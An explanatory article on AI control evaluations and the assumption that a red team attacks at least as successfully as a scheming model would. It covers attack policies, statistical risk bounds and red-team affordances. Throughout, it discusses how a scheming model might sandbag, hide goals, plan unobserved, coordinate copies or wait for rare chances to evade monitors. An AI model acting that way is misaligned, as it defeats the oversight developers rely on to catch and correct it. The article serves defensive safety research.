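# The red-team competitiveness assumption in AI control evaluations

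## What a control evaluation is

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm if the system were deliberately trying to cause it. The safeguards are everything a developer puts around a model in use to prevent or catch harmful actions, such as monitoring, human review, limits on access and ordinary computer security. Developers can run the test without believing that the system is trying to cause harm. People play the system's part and attack the safeguards, usually with a model trained or prompted for the purpose, and the developer measures how often the attacks succeed.

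The worry behind a control evaluation is scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheming model as one that has goals its developers did not intend, hides those goals and its abilities from its overseers, and pursues the goals through plans of several steps. The goal can be almost anything, as long as it gives the model a reason to hide it and act strategically. This definition is wider than some earlier ones, which described scheming as something a model does during training. It also covers a model that first forms such a plan partway through a task.

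### Why test for something that may not be there

A developer cannot show that a new model is not scheming just by observing it, because a scheming model would behave as well under observation as an honest one. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a January 2024 essay from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, addresses this problem. Redwood knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, and it judged that GPT-4 lacked that ability. It could not offer the same assurance for more capable models, so it proposed that developers treat them as untrusted and ask what they could get away with if they were scheming.

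That gives a developer two lines of defence. Alignment work aims to produce a model that does not scheme, and control work aims to build safeguards that hold even if it does, so a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Redwood Research compares this with how companies handle disloyal staff. A company that takes security seriously cannot establish that every employee is loyal, and it is easier to reason about what insiders can do than about what they want. The company therefore assumes that a few employees have been compromised and makes sure that those few cannot do great damage.

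Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product, which shows where a control evaluation fits:

P(harm from scheming) = P(model can scheme) × P(model will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it will scheme)

A control evaluation measures only the last factor and in effect sets the other two to 1. The paper offers the formula as a way to keep the arguments separate. It says that nobody can fill in trustworthy numbers yet, because current methods would very likely give miscalibrated ones. It also says that the science of alignment is too young to be the main support for an argument about the middle factor. So once a model is capable enough to scheme, the overall argument depends mostly on the last factor.

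### Where the method came from

Redwood's researchers demonstrated the method in a 2023 paper that measured how well different sets of safeguards held up in a simple programming setting. The January 2024 essay extended the idea to a developer's whole plan for training, testing and using a model. The researchers expected control to work for the first models useful enough to reduce the risk from later ones, but to fail for arbitrarily powerful models, because the people and weaker models doing the checking would fall too far behind.

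In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues from Apollo Research, Redwood, the UK AI Safety Institute and elsewhere built control evaluations into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from older safety-critical industries. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) included control evaluations among the company's ways of checking its defences against misaligned models.

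### How the process runs

Balesni and colleagues describe a control evaluation as a contest between two teams. The blue team designs and defends the safeguards, and the red team plays the scheming model. A judge decides whether the contest is fair and whether the evidence is sufficient. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to use a model as a software engineer on its internal systems but fears it might send confidential data to a machine outside the company.

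The blue team first describes its safeguards and argues that they would stop a model that tried to defeat them. The red team then lists the safety properties it thinks the model could still violate, such as "confidential data stays on company machines." For the most important of these, the red team proposes an attack and a set of tests that would show whether the attack works.

Before anything is run, the blue team may object that the red team's proposal is unfair, for instance because it relies on access that the model would never have. The judge then must decide whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the whole safety argument, whether the tests would detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If any answer is no, the red team must submit a better proposal.

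Once the judge accepts a proposal, the red team produces an attack policy, which is a model that it has prompted or trained to carry out the harmful plan. Someone has to choose the plan in advance, and the model then has to execute it on whatever inputs arise. Later sections treat these two jobs separately because they can fail for different reasons. In Redwood's version, people search for the plans and then try to train the untrusted model itself to execute them, so that the test draws on the abilities of the model that the company means to deploy. But if that model is scheming, it has a reason to perform badly for the red team and make the safeguards look better than they are. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Elicitation is their term for prompting, training and equipping a model to try to bring out everything it can do.

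The attack policy runs in a safe imitation of the deployment, with the same safeguards and similar work but nothing valuable within reach. A harmless outcome therefore has to stand in for the real harm. In the invented case, the company plants a file of meaningless data and treats its arrival on an outside machine as if real secrets had been lost. The stand-in should be about as hard to bring about as the harm it represents. If it is much harder, the test makes the safeguards look more effective than they are.

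The next step is to count the successful attacks. Suppose the red team makes 2,000 attempts and the file gets out in 6 of them before anyone notices. That is a success rate of 0.3 per cent, which passes if the teams had agreed on a limit of 1 per cent. Redwood Research recommends counting an attempt as a win for the safeguards whenever they catch the model in the act, on the grounds that a developer with proof of a scheming model is far more likely to shut it down until there is a credible remedy. A developer that doubts it would react this way should count differently.

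After a pass, the teams move on to the red team's next proposal. After a failure, the blue team has to change its safeguards, and a new round begins. Deployment can go ahead when the red team has no further proposals that the judge will accept. The red team may still bring new proposals afterwards, and the judge may pause or restrict the deployment in response.

This process is likely to be messier in practice. Balesni and colleagues call it a basic skeleton, and in 2024 they noted that nobody had tested it extensively. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* draws on a long technical example worked out with the same UK institute. Its author had once thought a control evaluation could turn a red team and some computing power into a reliable bound on risk, but he came away thinking that it depends on judgement at every step. Evaluators have to choose the tasks,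 decide how far the red team may modify the model, and work out what a success rate in the imitation implies about the real deployment. For example, a test built from short tasks may be useless against a model that would spread its plan over a long period.

### The nuclear-plant comparison

American nuclear power plants have faced a similar test since 1991. In a force-on-force inspection, a mock adversary force attacks the plant and the plant's guards try to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* says the attackers try to enter the plant's vital area and simulate damage to a "target set" of important safety components. The simulated damage is a stand-in outcome, as the planted file is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, last revised in 2024, says each plant needs two sets of guards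 during the exercise, one to take part and one to keep protecting the plant.

The exercises have exposed weaknesses. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the regulator. By his count, inspectors had tested 57 plants by 1998, and guards at 27 of them failed to stop the mock attackers even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He estimates that about five to ten per cent of plants a year have failed recently. The owners presumably believed their defences would work, which is a fair argument for testing safeguards by attacking them instead of only reading a description of them.

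The quality of the mock attackers has been a recurring problem. Before September 2001, plant operators often drew them from their own guards, other plants and state police teams, with inconsistent results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later brought in a force trained to its standards and kept it separate from the plants' guards. Lyman reports that in April 2026 the commission decided to hand the exercises back to the plants by 2028, with commission staff as observers. He considers this a serious step backwards.

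Control evaluations differ from these exercises in how much is known about the adversary. A nuclear plant has a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers it must be able to repel. The mock attackers are people standing in for other people, and advisers from US Special Operations Command can judge whether they fought well. Nobody has a comparable description of a scheming model, and the red team in a control evaluation may be standing in for a model that can do things its members cannot.

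### How it differs from other tests

Developers already run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do some harmful thing. The research organisation METR, for example, investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Redwood Research treats such a test as a special case of a control evaluation in which the developer has put no safeguards in place. If the model cannot do harm even then, the developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. This argument is simpler than one that relies on safeguards, but it works only until models become capable enough to do the harm. Shah and colleagues thought it appropriate for the models of April 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. Once it does, a developer needs evidence about the model and its safeguards together.

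Red teaming for misuse is closer in form to a control evaluation. The red team poses as a malicious customer who wants the model's help with something harmful, and tries to get past the model's refusals and the developer's other defences. Shah and colleagues describe a control evaluation as the extension of this practice to misalignment. The adversary is now the model itself, so the red team prompts or fine-tunes it to attempt the harm, and the developer sees how far it gets. Refusals offer no protection here, since a scheming model would not refuse to carry out its own plan. Misuse testers can also imagine their opponent more easily, because it is a person, though perhaps one with more time and money than they have.

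Finally, some evaluations test whether a model is misaligned. They often give the model a staged opportunity to misbehave, called a honeypot, and record whether it takes it. Good behaviour in such a test is hard to interpret. The model may have no bad intentions, may have recognised the staging, or may have believed the opportunity was real but judged the risk of discovery too high. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that there were no reliable methods for assessing how misaligned a model is. A control evaluation avoids this problem because it doesn't try to assess the model's goals. The attack policy attacks because the red team made it do so, so neither its attacks nor a pass is evidence about whether the original model is scheming.

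Passing a control evaluation supports a claim about harm, namely that a scheming model could not get past the safeguards often enough to matter, because the red team could not. This inference holds only if the red team's attack policies succeed at least about as often as a real scheming model would. That condition is the assumption of red-team competitiveness.

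## What the assumption says and how it turns a result into a risk bound

The assumption has two published versions. Redwood's researchers, who named red-team competitiveness, want the red team's models to cause the stand-in outcome in the test about as well as a real misaligned model could cause the real harm against the same safeguards. Balesni and colleagues go further and require the red team to be more capable than the AI system at subverting the safeguards. Otherwise, they argue, the red team's failure would not be strong evidence that the system would fail too.

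### Parity, superiority and a safety margin

Redwood's version compares success rates, while Balesni and colleagues compare capabilities. A capable team can still get poor results, for instance if it has two days for work that needs two months. A risk bound depends on success rates, so the red team's greater capability matters only as a reason to expect it to succeed more often than the AI would.

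The two versions also treat the stand-in outcome differently. Redwood's researchers compare the stand-in with the real harm, so their version assumes that the two are about equally hard to achieve. Balesni and colleagues list this as a separate assumption. Keeping it separate is clearer, because a test whose stand-in is too hard to achieve is flawed even if the red team is very strong. The narrower sense of red-team competitiveness compares only the two success rates.

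Parity between the red team and the model is enough in principle. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 per cent chance of harm and the red team succeeds 0.9 per cent of the time. If the model would do exactly as well, the risk is acceptable. But "about as well" could also describe a model that succeeds a third more often, which would make the risk 1.2 per cent. Assuming superiority rules this out but gives a looser bound. If the red team is three times as successful as the model, its success rate overstates the risk threefold, and the developer may reject safeguards that were good enough.

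A developer that cannot show superiority can add a safety margin. It assumes that the model might succeed up to m times as often as the red team, and requires the red team's success rate to stay below the acceptable risk divided by m. With m = 3 and an acceptable risk of 1 per cent, the red team has to stay below about 0.33 per cent. However, any particular value of m is hard to justify, and no value helps if the red team completely lacks an ability that the attack depends on, because its success rate is then zero and multiplying it by m still gives zero, even if the model could succeed.

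Evaluators can also build the margin into the test by giving the red team advantages that a real model might lack. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several that its author often grants, such as exact knowledge of the safeguards. This margin may shrink as models improve, and Redwood Research's takeaways from its safety-case exercise include the author's view that control might not justify high confidence once it does.

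### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An attack here means a whole strategy for the deployment, including when to act, and its execution. With the safeguards fixed, R(a) is the probability that attack a ends in an unacceptable outcome. An attempt that the overseers stop in time does not count as a success. This matches the claim Shah and colleagues want control evaluations to support, that the developer would notice harmful outputs and take corrective action that prevents the harm.

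R(red) is the value for the best attack the red team found, and R(model) is the value for the attack a scheming model would actually use. R(worst) is the value for the most effective attack possible. By definition,

R(red) ≤ R(worst) and R(model) ≤ R(worst)

but the definitions do not settle whether R(red) or R(model) is larger.

Testing on its own gives a developer only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. If the red team's best attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the worst case is at least 20 per cent, however good or bad the red team was. If the best attack succeeds only 0.3 per cent of the time, the worst case is at least 0.3 per cent, but it could also be 60 per cent.

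A safety case needs an upper bound on R(model), and for that the developer has to add a premise:

R(model) ≤ R(red)

This is red-team competitiveness in symbols. If it holds and R(red) is at most 1 per cent, then R(model) is at most 1 per cent too. The assumption does not require the red team to find the worst possible attack. The bound still holds if some attack would succeed every time, as long as neither the red team nor the model would ever think of it.

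If an evaluation fails, for example because the red team succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the developer knows that someone can beat the safeguards. R(model) could still be low, however, because the model may be a worse attacker than the red team. Holding back the deployment is a sensible precaution, but the developer has not measured how dangerous the model is.

### The other premises

The inequality compares two attackers in the same deployment. The red team actually attacks in an imitation of that deployment, and only a limited number of times. The full inference therefore has three steps:

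R(model in deployment) ≤ R(red in deployment) ≤ R(red in test) ≤ u

The first step is the competitiveness assumption. The second holds if the test is no harder for the red team than the real deployment would be. In the third, u is an upper limit that the evaluators calculate from the number of successes, at a stated confidence level. If all three steps hold, u also limits the overall risk from scheming. Balesni and colleagues express that risk as a product, and the other two factors, for whether the model can scheme and whether it will, cannot exceed 1.

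Balesni and colleagues list sufficient elicitation and good incentives for the red team as separate assumptions. Both belong to the first step of this chain, because a sandbagging model, or a red team that prefers the deployment to go ahead, lowers R(red) without changing R(model).

The second step concerns how closely the test resembles the deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean test result places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless the evaluator adds an assumption linking the test to the deployment. Kaur proves this with a simple case in which all the harm occurs on one kind of task, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the real work. The test can then come out clean even though the deployment causes harm most of the time.

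Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Evaluators should therefore check whether test prompts resemble real attacks rather than assume it. The comparison does not show that these sets imitate attackers badly, because the queries were ordinary traffic and not real attacks.

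Redwood's researchers suggest handling this the way engineers handle lift safety. A manufacturer must show that a lift is safe up to its rated load, and the operator must stay within that load. A developer could likewise state the conditions its safeguards can handle, such as the largest number of tasks or the highest rate of false alarms, and run the evaluation under the worst of those conditions. If the deployment goes outside that range, the developer needs a new evaluation.

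The chain also covers only the harms that the evaluators tested for. If they test for three outcomes and get a limit of 1 per cent for each, the chance that at least one of them happens is at most 3 per cent. If there is a fourth outcome that nobody considered, the tests put no limit on the total risk. The scenarios that Balesni and colleagues use to motivate their work include a model that distorts safety research, one that tampers with its successor's training data, and one that wins over influential people. They point out that there is no agreed procedure for making sure such a list is complete.

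Finally, the safeguards have to stay as they were in the test. Balesni and colleagues expect human reviewers to become less vigilant after long periods without incidents, and they note that someone who stole the model could run it without safeguards. Further training after the evaluation may also raise R(model) while the measured R(red) stays the same. Redwood's researchers propose repeating the evaluation at regular intervals, for example whenever the effective computing power used in training has quadrupled, and making each evaluation strict enough to cover the growth in ability before the next.

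### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a red team runs one attack policy 300 times and never succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. If p is 2 per cent, that chance is about 0.2 per cent, so the evaluators can fairly safely rule out a rate of 2 per cent. If p is 0.5 per cent, the chance is 22 per cent, so they cannot rule that rate out. By convention, they set a 95 per cent upper limit at the value of p for which the chance is 5 per cent. With 300 runs, the limit for that attack policy is about 1 per cent.

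Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit after n clean runs at roughly 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact formula, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. For 300 runs, the upper limit is 0.99 per cent at α = 0.05 (95 per cent confidence) and 1.5 per cent at α = 0.01 (99 per cent confidence).

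The formula comes from medicine, where small trials often record no side effects. In Carter and Woolson's example, researchers test a treatment meant to prevent the hearing loss that a cancer drug causes in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 per cent, but little more.

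If one run in 300 succeeds, the observed rate is 0.33 per cent, but the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. The safeguards then no longer pass if the developer requires 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. In the earlier example of 6 successes in 2,000 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.6 per cent, so the safeguards still pass.

Lower limits also need many more runs. By Kaur's figures, showing a rate below 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs, below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 and below 0.01 per cent takes 29,956. A safety margin also increases the number of runs needed. With m = 3 and an acceptable risk of 1 per cent, the red team needs about 900 clean runs instead of 299.

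All these figures assume independent runs. If the evaluators made their 300 tasks by writing 30 and producing ten variants of each, an attack that fails on one variant will probably fail on the others. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.9 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers to model the dependence directly.

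The evaluators also have to notice the successes. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. In a control evaluation, the most important successes are those the safeguards missed, so the evaluators need another way to recognise them. If they would notice only half of all successes, 300 runs with none noticed give an upper limit of 2 per cent instead of 1.

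Lastly, the 1 per cent limit applies to one attempt, and a deployment may give the model many. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the safeguards catch the model with probability c, and otherwise the model tries again. If the developer shuts the model down the first time it is caught, the chance that the model eventually succeeds is s/(s + c). If s is 1 per cent, that chance is about 2 per cent when c is 50 per cent, but 50 per cent when c is also 1 per cent. So the evaluators also need to know how often a failed attempt goes unnoticed. Redwood's researchers recommend measuring such quantities separately and combining them in a mathematical model, because running a full mock deployment would cost too much.

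### Attacks that nobody tried

More runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate of the red team's attack policy, but no information about any other policy. Suppose this policy succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, while an attack that nobody considered would succeed 30 per cent of the time. The results would look the same if the second attack did not exist, even after three million runs of the first. Kaur draws a similar conclusion about clean results in general. When harm is rare under the testers' procedure, a model that another procedure could push into causing the harm is almost as likely to produce a clean result as a model that could never cause it.

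The 300 runs all use the same plan, so they provide 300 samples of how well the model executes it but only one sample of the red team's ability to find a plan. Kaur likewise counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial when the expert adjusts each attempt based on the last. A second trial requires a different person or random seed, with no information shared from the first.

This way of counting leaves little evidence about plans. If one red team fails to find a workable plan, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance that a similar team would find one is 95 per cent. If five independent teams all fail, the limit is still 45 per cent. These figures apply only to teams of the same kind, so to apply them to the model, the developer has to assume that the model is no better at planning than those teams.

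### Several attacks and several tests

Red teams usually try more than one attack, and R(red) is the success rate of the best one. An average would be misleading, because a scheming model has no reason to choose among attacks at random. Suppose the red team runs five attacks 300 times each. Four never succeed and the fifth succeeds 12 times. The fifth attack's success rate is 4 per cent, and a model that found it could use it every time. The average over all 1,500 runs is 0.8 per cent, which would meet a limit of 1 per cent even though the fifth attack exceeds it.

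Running several tests also gives the evaluators several chances to be wrong. If they calculate ten separate 95 per cent limits from independent tests, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests, so that each of the ten limits has 99.5 per cent confidence. After 300 clean runs for each attack, the correction raises each limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.75 per cent. Getting back to 1 per cent takes 528 clean runs for each attack.

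A developer needs the correction when it relies on all ten limits at once, for example when it adds up the limits for ten different harms. For a limit on the worst of a fixed set of attacks, it can take the highest of the ten 95 per cent limits without correction, because the most dangerous attack has a valid limit of its own and the highest limit cannot be lower than that one.

Repeated rounds of testing need it too. Suppose the safeguards let 1 per cent of attacks through, and the blue team's repairs after each failure make no difference. Each round of 300 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of having no successful attacks by luck. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such clean round is about 40 per cent, and a developer that stops at the first one will report an undeserved pass.

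### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the red team and the model would attack in completely different ways but would both succeed 3 per cent of the time. The red team is still competitive, because the definition compares success rates, not methods. The evaluators measure 3 per cent, and the safeguards rightly fail the evaluation. Redwood's researchers accept that the red team does not have to find every failure a scheming model could find, provided the ones it does find are as likely to succeed.

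The assumption can stop holding when the blue team repairs its safeguards. If the blue team blocks only the method it has seen, the red team's success rate falls to nearly zero while the model's stays at 3 per cent, and the next evaluation produces a false pass. The red team is no longer competitive against the new safeguards, so the developer has to justify the assumption again after every repair. Redwood's researchers suggest testing repairs against attacks that the blue team has not seen, though they warn that this may not fully solve the problem. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail the blue team learns about successful attacks, so that it has to look for more general solutions.

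A red team can also outperform the model on average and still do worse in the cases that matter. In an invented example, a model works through 10,000 tasks, and one happens to give it an unusually good opportunity.

| | Success rate on an ordinary task | Success rate on the rare opportunity | Average over all 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 0.5% | 2% | 0.50% |
| Model | 0.1% | 80% | 0.11% |

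The red team is the more capable attacker by average success rate, which is more than four times the model's. But a scheming model does not have to attack on ordinary tasks. If it can recognise the opportunity, it can wait and attack only then, which makes R(model) 80 per cent. A red team that waited for the same opportunity would succeed 2 per cent of the time. The assumption is false in this case, which is why R(a) has to describe a strategy for the whole deployment, including when to act.

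Testing on a random sample of tasks would probably miss the problem, since a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including the one that matters. Redwood's researchers propose that evaluators include more of the tasks on which the attack policy plans to act, then adjust for how rare those tasks really are. This works for opportunities that the red team has spotted, but not for one that only the model would recognise.

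The last case is a model that does harm without scheming. Balesni and colleagues describe one that someone has secretly trained to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. Such a model needs no goals or plans of its own. They do not count this as scheming, but they think a full safety case should cover it, and they suggest that control measures might catch the behaviour. They also consider models that scheme inconsistently, and expect the threat from those to stay within particular deployments and be easier to deal with.

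A control evaluation can also cover confused or tampered-with models. An attack policy could in principle produce anything such a model would produce, including its accidents, so no such model can do worse than R(worst). If the model also causes harm no more often than the red team's best attack, u limits its risk too. This condition is usually easier to believe of a model that causes harm by accident than of a scheming one, because the former isn't choosing when to cause harm or trying to avoid notice. Redwood Research's working assumption that the AIs are consistently trying to subvert the safeguards is conservative for the same reason.

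The tampered-with model is a harder case than the accidental one because it is carrying out the plan of a person who may know the company's systems better than the red team does. The red team then has to be at least as good as the person and the model together.

How to score accidents is a different problem. Counting every catch as a win assumes that the developer then shuts the model down. A developer that catches an accident will probably correct it and keep using the model, which could then cause another. If each occasion has an independent 1 per cent chance of serious harm and nothing stops the series, serious harm becomes more likely than not after 69 occasions.

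## What the red team is allowed to know and do

Whether a red team matches a scheming model depends partly on the red team's affordances, meaning what the evaluators allow it to know, use and do. The red team can ignore any affordance it doesn't need, so granting one may raise R(red) but should not lower it. Granting more affordances is therefore one way to build in a safety margin, and it makes the premise R(model) ≤ R(red) more plausible.

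### The affordances and what each one covers

A red team can spend weeks planning, while a deployed model would have to plan during its other work, without writing down reasoning that its overseers might read. The extra time allows for the possibility that the model plans faster or better than the people do. This is an advantage only if the developer limits how long models can think unobserved. A model that worked at thirty times human speed and could plan in secret throughout a six-month deployment would do fifteen years' worth of thinking. In its takeaways from the safety-case exercise, Redwood Research attributes much of the tractability of control to untrusted models being "time-bound", and concludes that tighter limits would make them easier to control.

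The red team also gets a full description of the safeguards, because a real model might know a good deal about them. In Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, Buck Shlegeris lists several ways it could find out. It may have read news reports and published papers about the company, or the company may have trained it on internal facts to make it better at its job. It could guess much of the rest, and some safeguards are visible to any model that works under them.

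Evaluators let the red team study what kinds of tasks the model will receive and how common each kind is. In the invented software company, the red team could read last year's requests. A deployed model would learn similar things from its training and daily work, and could use them to judge whether an opportunity is unusually good.

The red team has a clearer advantage in being allowed repeated attempts. It can try an attack in the imitation deployment, see why it failed and change it. Balesni and colleagues expect that a real model could rarely do this, because a failed attempt would probably expose it. They note an exception: if safeguards correct suspicious work without anyone investigating, a model could fail many times before anyone noticed. Where failures would be noticed, the red team's chance to practise compensates for the possibility that a model might choose a better plan on its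 first try.

Red teams may also use mathematical optimisation. If the attacker can choose a quantity, such as how often to act, the team can calculate the value that gives the best chance of success. The evaluation then covers a model whose strategic judgement is good enough to choose a value close to that one without calculating it.

All of these affordances improve the attack plan. Training the attack policy improves how well it carries out the plan, and can bring out skills that the model would otherwise hide from its developers. Training also gives the policy practice that a real scheming model would lack, since that model would be carrying out its plan for the first time in a real attack.

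A model trained on a large part of the world's writing has some information on almost every subject, a range that no red team of ten people can match. Outside experts and ordinary tools such as search engines narrow that gap. Balesni and colleagues also suggest using less capable AI systems that the developer trusts, so that people can keep up with a model more capable than they are. These systems are easier to trust because they are less capable, but this also limits how much they can help.

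Finally, the evaluators decide how many models the red team controls. They usually let the red team give every copy of the model the same coordinated plan, in case real copies could cooperate without their overseers noticing. Deployments often include other models too. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Soto (2025) asks which of these the red team may replace with hostile versions. Some are so small that nobody expects them to be competently misaligned, but the institute had not yet found a clear cutoff.

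### What stays hidden from the red team

The evaluators withhold the test inputs from the red team. In the software company, the red team might read ten thousand past requests but never see the 500 in the test. If it had those 500, it could write the best attack on each by hand and have the attack policy output them. The test would then measure how well people can attack with unlimited preparation, whereas a deployed model has to produce its attack while working on whatever request comes in.

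The red team also doesn't learn the outcome of the blue team's random choices. It may know that human reviewers check one output in fifty, for example, but not which ones. While training the attack policy, the red team may use the evaluators' independent check on whether an attack worked, but the policy has no access to that check during the test, because a real model wouldn't have it.

### Generous about plans, strict about execution

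These rules let the red team prepare as much as it likes, but the attack policy then has to generate each attack itself. Shlegeris explains this requirement with an example from Redwood's first experiments, in which the attack policy sometimes produced an attack that got past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often this happened and used that frequency as their estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the existence of such an attack made the safeguards worthless.

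In the earlier notation, they estimated R(red), not R(worst). If, for example, 3 outputs in 1,000 get through, the measured risk is 0.3 per cent. An evaluator who assumed that the model would always find one of those three outputs would put the risk at 100 per cent, and would have to do the same for any safeguards with a single gap.

Evaluators measure how well the model executes a plan, but they generously assume that its plan would be as good as the best the red team can devise, because planning is much harder to test than execution. A company can collect thousands of programming tasks, train the model on some of them and measure its skill on the rest. For a given set of safeguards, there may be only a handful of ideas that make a plan good, and once the model has learned those in training, the evaluators have no new ones to test it on. The assumption they make instead is about how well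 people plan, and it needs its own defence.

Shlegeris came to regret calling this method a "control evaluation", because people also use the term for any experiment that estimates the harm a scheming model could do. He suggests "black-box plan-conservative control evaluation" instead. "Plan-conservative" refers to the generous assumption about plans. "Black-box" indicates that the method does not suit safeguards that read the model's internal activity, which he thinks need specialised tests.

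### The case for generous assumptions

Safeguards that hold against an attacker with all these advantages will also hold against one that lacks some of them. Granting the advantages is easier to justify if real models could have them, and Shlegeris argues that the assumptions may come true, or nearly true, while control is still useful. He thinks a very intelligent person who knows mathematics and game theory can often find, in less than an hour, a near-optimal strategy against the safeguards he expects companies to use. To match that, a model would need to do about an hour's worth of such thinking where its overseers could not read it, but it would not need superhuman planning.

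He is less sure about coordination between copies, and thinks it could go either way for models at the level of top human experts. He also expects training to make competent schemers relatively more common, because training models not to scheme is more likely to eliminate the clumsy ones.

Shlegeris sketches a sequence in which the first scheming models lack some of these abilities, later ones have them all, and still later ones are too powerful for control to work. The generous assumptions fit the models in the middle. He thinks it plausible that the earliest catastrophic risk will come from the earlier, less competent models, which is a reason to do some research without these assumptions.

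He also argues that evaluators could not confidently show that a model lacks these abilities. To measure an ability in a model that may be sandbagging, they have to train it on the task, and the training may teach the ability instead of revealing it. For instance, he knows of no way to measure how well copies of a model coordinate without training that might greatly improve their coordination. Without a research advance, he expects that evaluators will have to guess from the model's general performance. If they assume that the model has the ability, they don't need to measure it.

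The assumptions are also easy to write into a standard. A regulator could require that a red team with unlimited preparation, but no access to the test inputs, succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If a rule instead let developers argue from their model's particular weaknesses, someone would have to assess each argument. Some developers might mislead the regulator on purpose, and others might do so unintentionally by running a dozen weak experiments and relying on the few that happened to look reassuring.

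Shlegeris compares this approach with a rule from cryptography. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces it to an 1883 article on military cryptography by August Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should stay secure even if an enemy steals it. The security must come from the key alone, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

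In a control evaluation, the safeguards correspond to the cipher system, and the blue team's random choices correspond to the key. A company can draw a new sample of outputs for review every day, but it cannot easily replace its whole oversight system once a model has learned how that system works.

Shlegeris concedes that the analogy is imperfect. American security officials used to assume that the first unit of any new device would end up in the Kremlin, but an AI developer may have much more control over what its own model finds out. Also, a good cipher is just as secure when the enemy knows its design, whereas safeguards that work well against a model ignorant of them may do badly in a test against a fully informed red team.

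### What generosity costs

The most direct drawback of giving the red team inside knowledge is that, like any safety margin, it can lead developers to reject good safeguards. A fully informed red team might succeed 4 per cent of the time, while the same team without inside knowledge would succeed 0.5 per cent of the time. If the limit is 1 per cent and the real model has no inside knowledge, the safeguards fail the evaluation even though they would have worked. The developer then has to buy more expensive safeguards, restrict a useful model, or ignore the result.

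Safeguards that are easy to add can also look worse than they are. Having one copy of a model check another's work is useless if the copies cooperate perfectly, but Shlegeris thinks it probably works very well if they cannot or do not. A developer that ranked its safeguards only by red-team results would give this one no credit. He recommends spending most of the effort under the conservative assumptions, then using judgement to give such safeguards extra weight. This may improve the developer's choices, but it does not lower the measured bound.

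The calculated attack strategy may be one that no model could work out unaided. In one study of how often an attacker should act, the researchers needed GPUs to find the answer, and Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think a model could do that in its head. He still knows of no equally principled alternative to assuming that the model picks the best available strategy. This assumption may overestimate the model only modestly, because a small error near a smooth maximum makes little difference to the result. A model with a good rough guess could therefore do almost as well as one using the calculated strategy.

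Even under generous rules, someone has to judge which models count as trusted and how far the red team may use automated searches for weaknesses in them. Unlimited searching could make the attack policy much stronger than any real model's. Redwood's researchers suggest that the red team could practise on a different version of the trusted model from the one used in the test.

When he wrote the essay, Shlegeris was less enthusiastic about these assumptions than a year earlier, and thought that about half of control research should use them. He had come to doubt that AI companies would make clear safety cases or that governments would force them to. He wrote that if AI surpasses human abilities within five years, it is more likely than not that no leading company will follow a plan backed by clear evidence that catastrophic risk stays below 1 per cent a year. The assumptions were useful in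 large part because they made such evidence easy to check, so they are less useful if nobody asks for it. He would still consider it reasonable to impose them on companies if the political will existed. He changed his mind about whether anyone will demand a strict test, which is no reason to put less trust in a pass under rules that favour the red team.

### Matching the affordances to the model

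Soto describes a less generous approach. If tests show that a model lacks some ability, even after allowances for sandbagging, he thinks the evaluators should probably forbid the red team to fine-tune that ability into the attack policy, because this would make the red team stronger than the adversary it represents. He proposes that a neutral "green team" make such decisions in consultation with outside experts. The aim is a test that developers can afford to run and that still shows whether the safeguards are sufficient.

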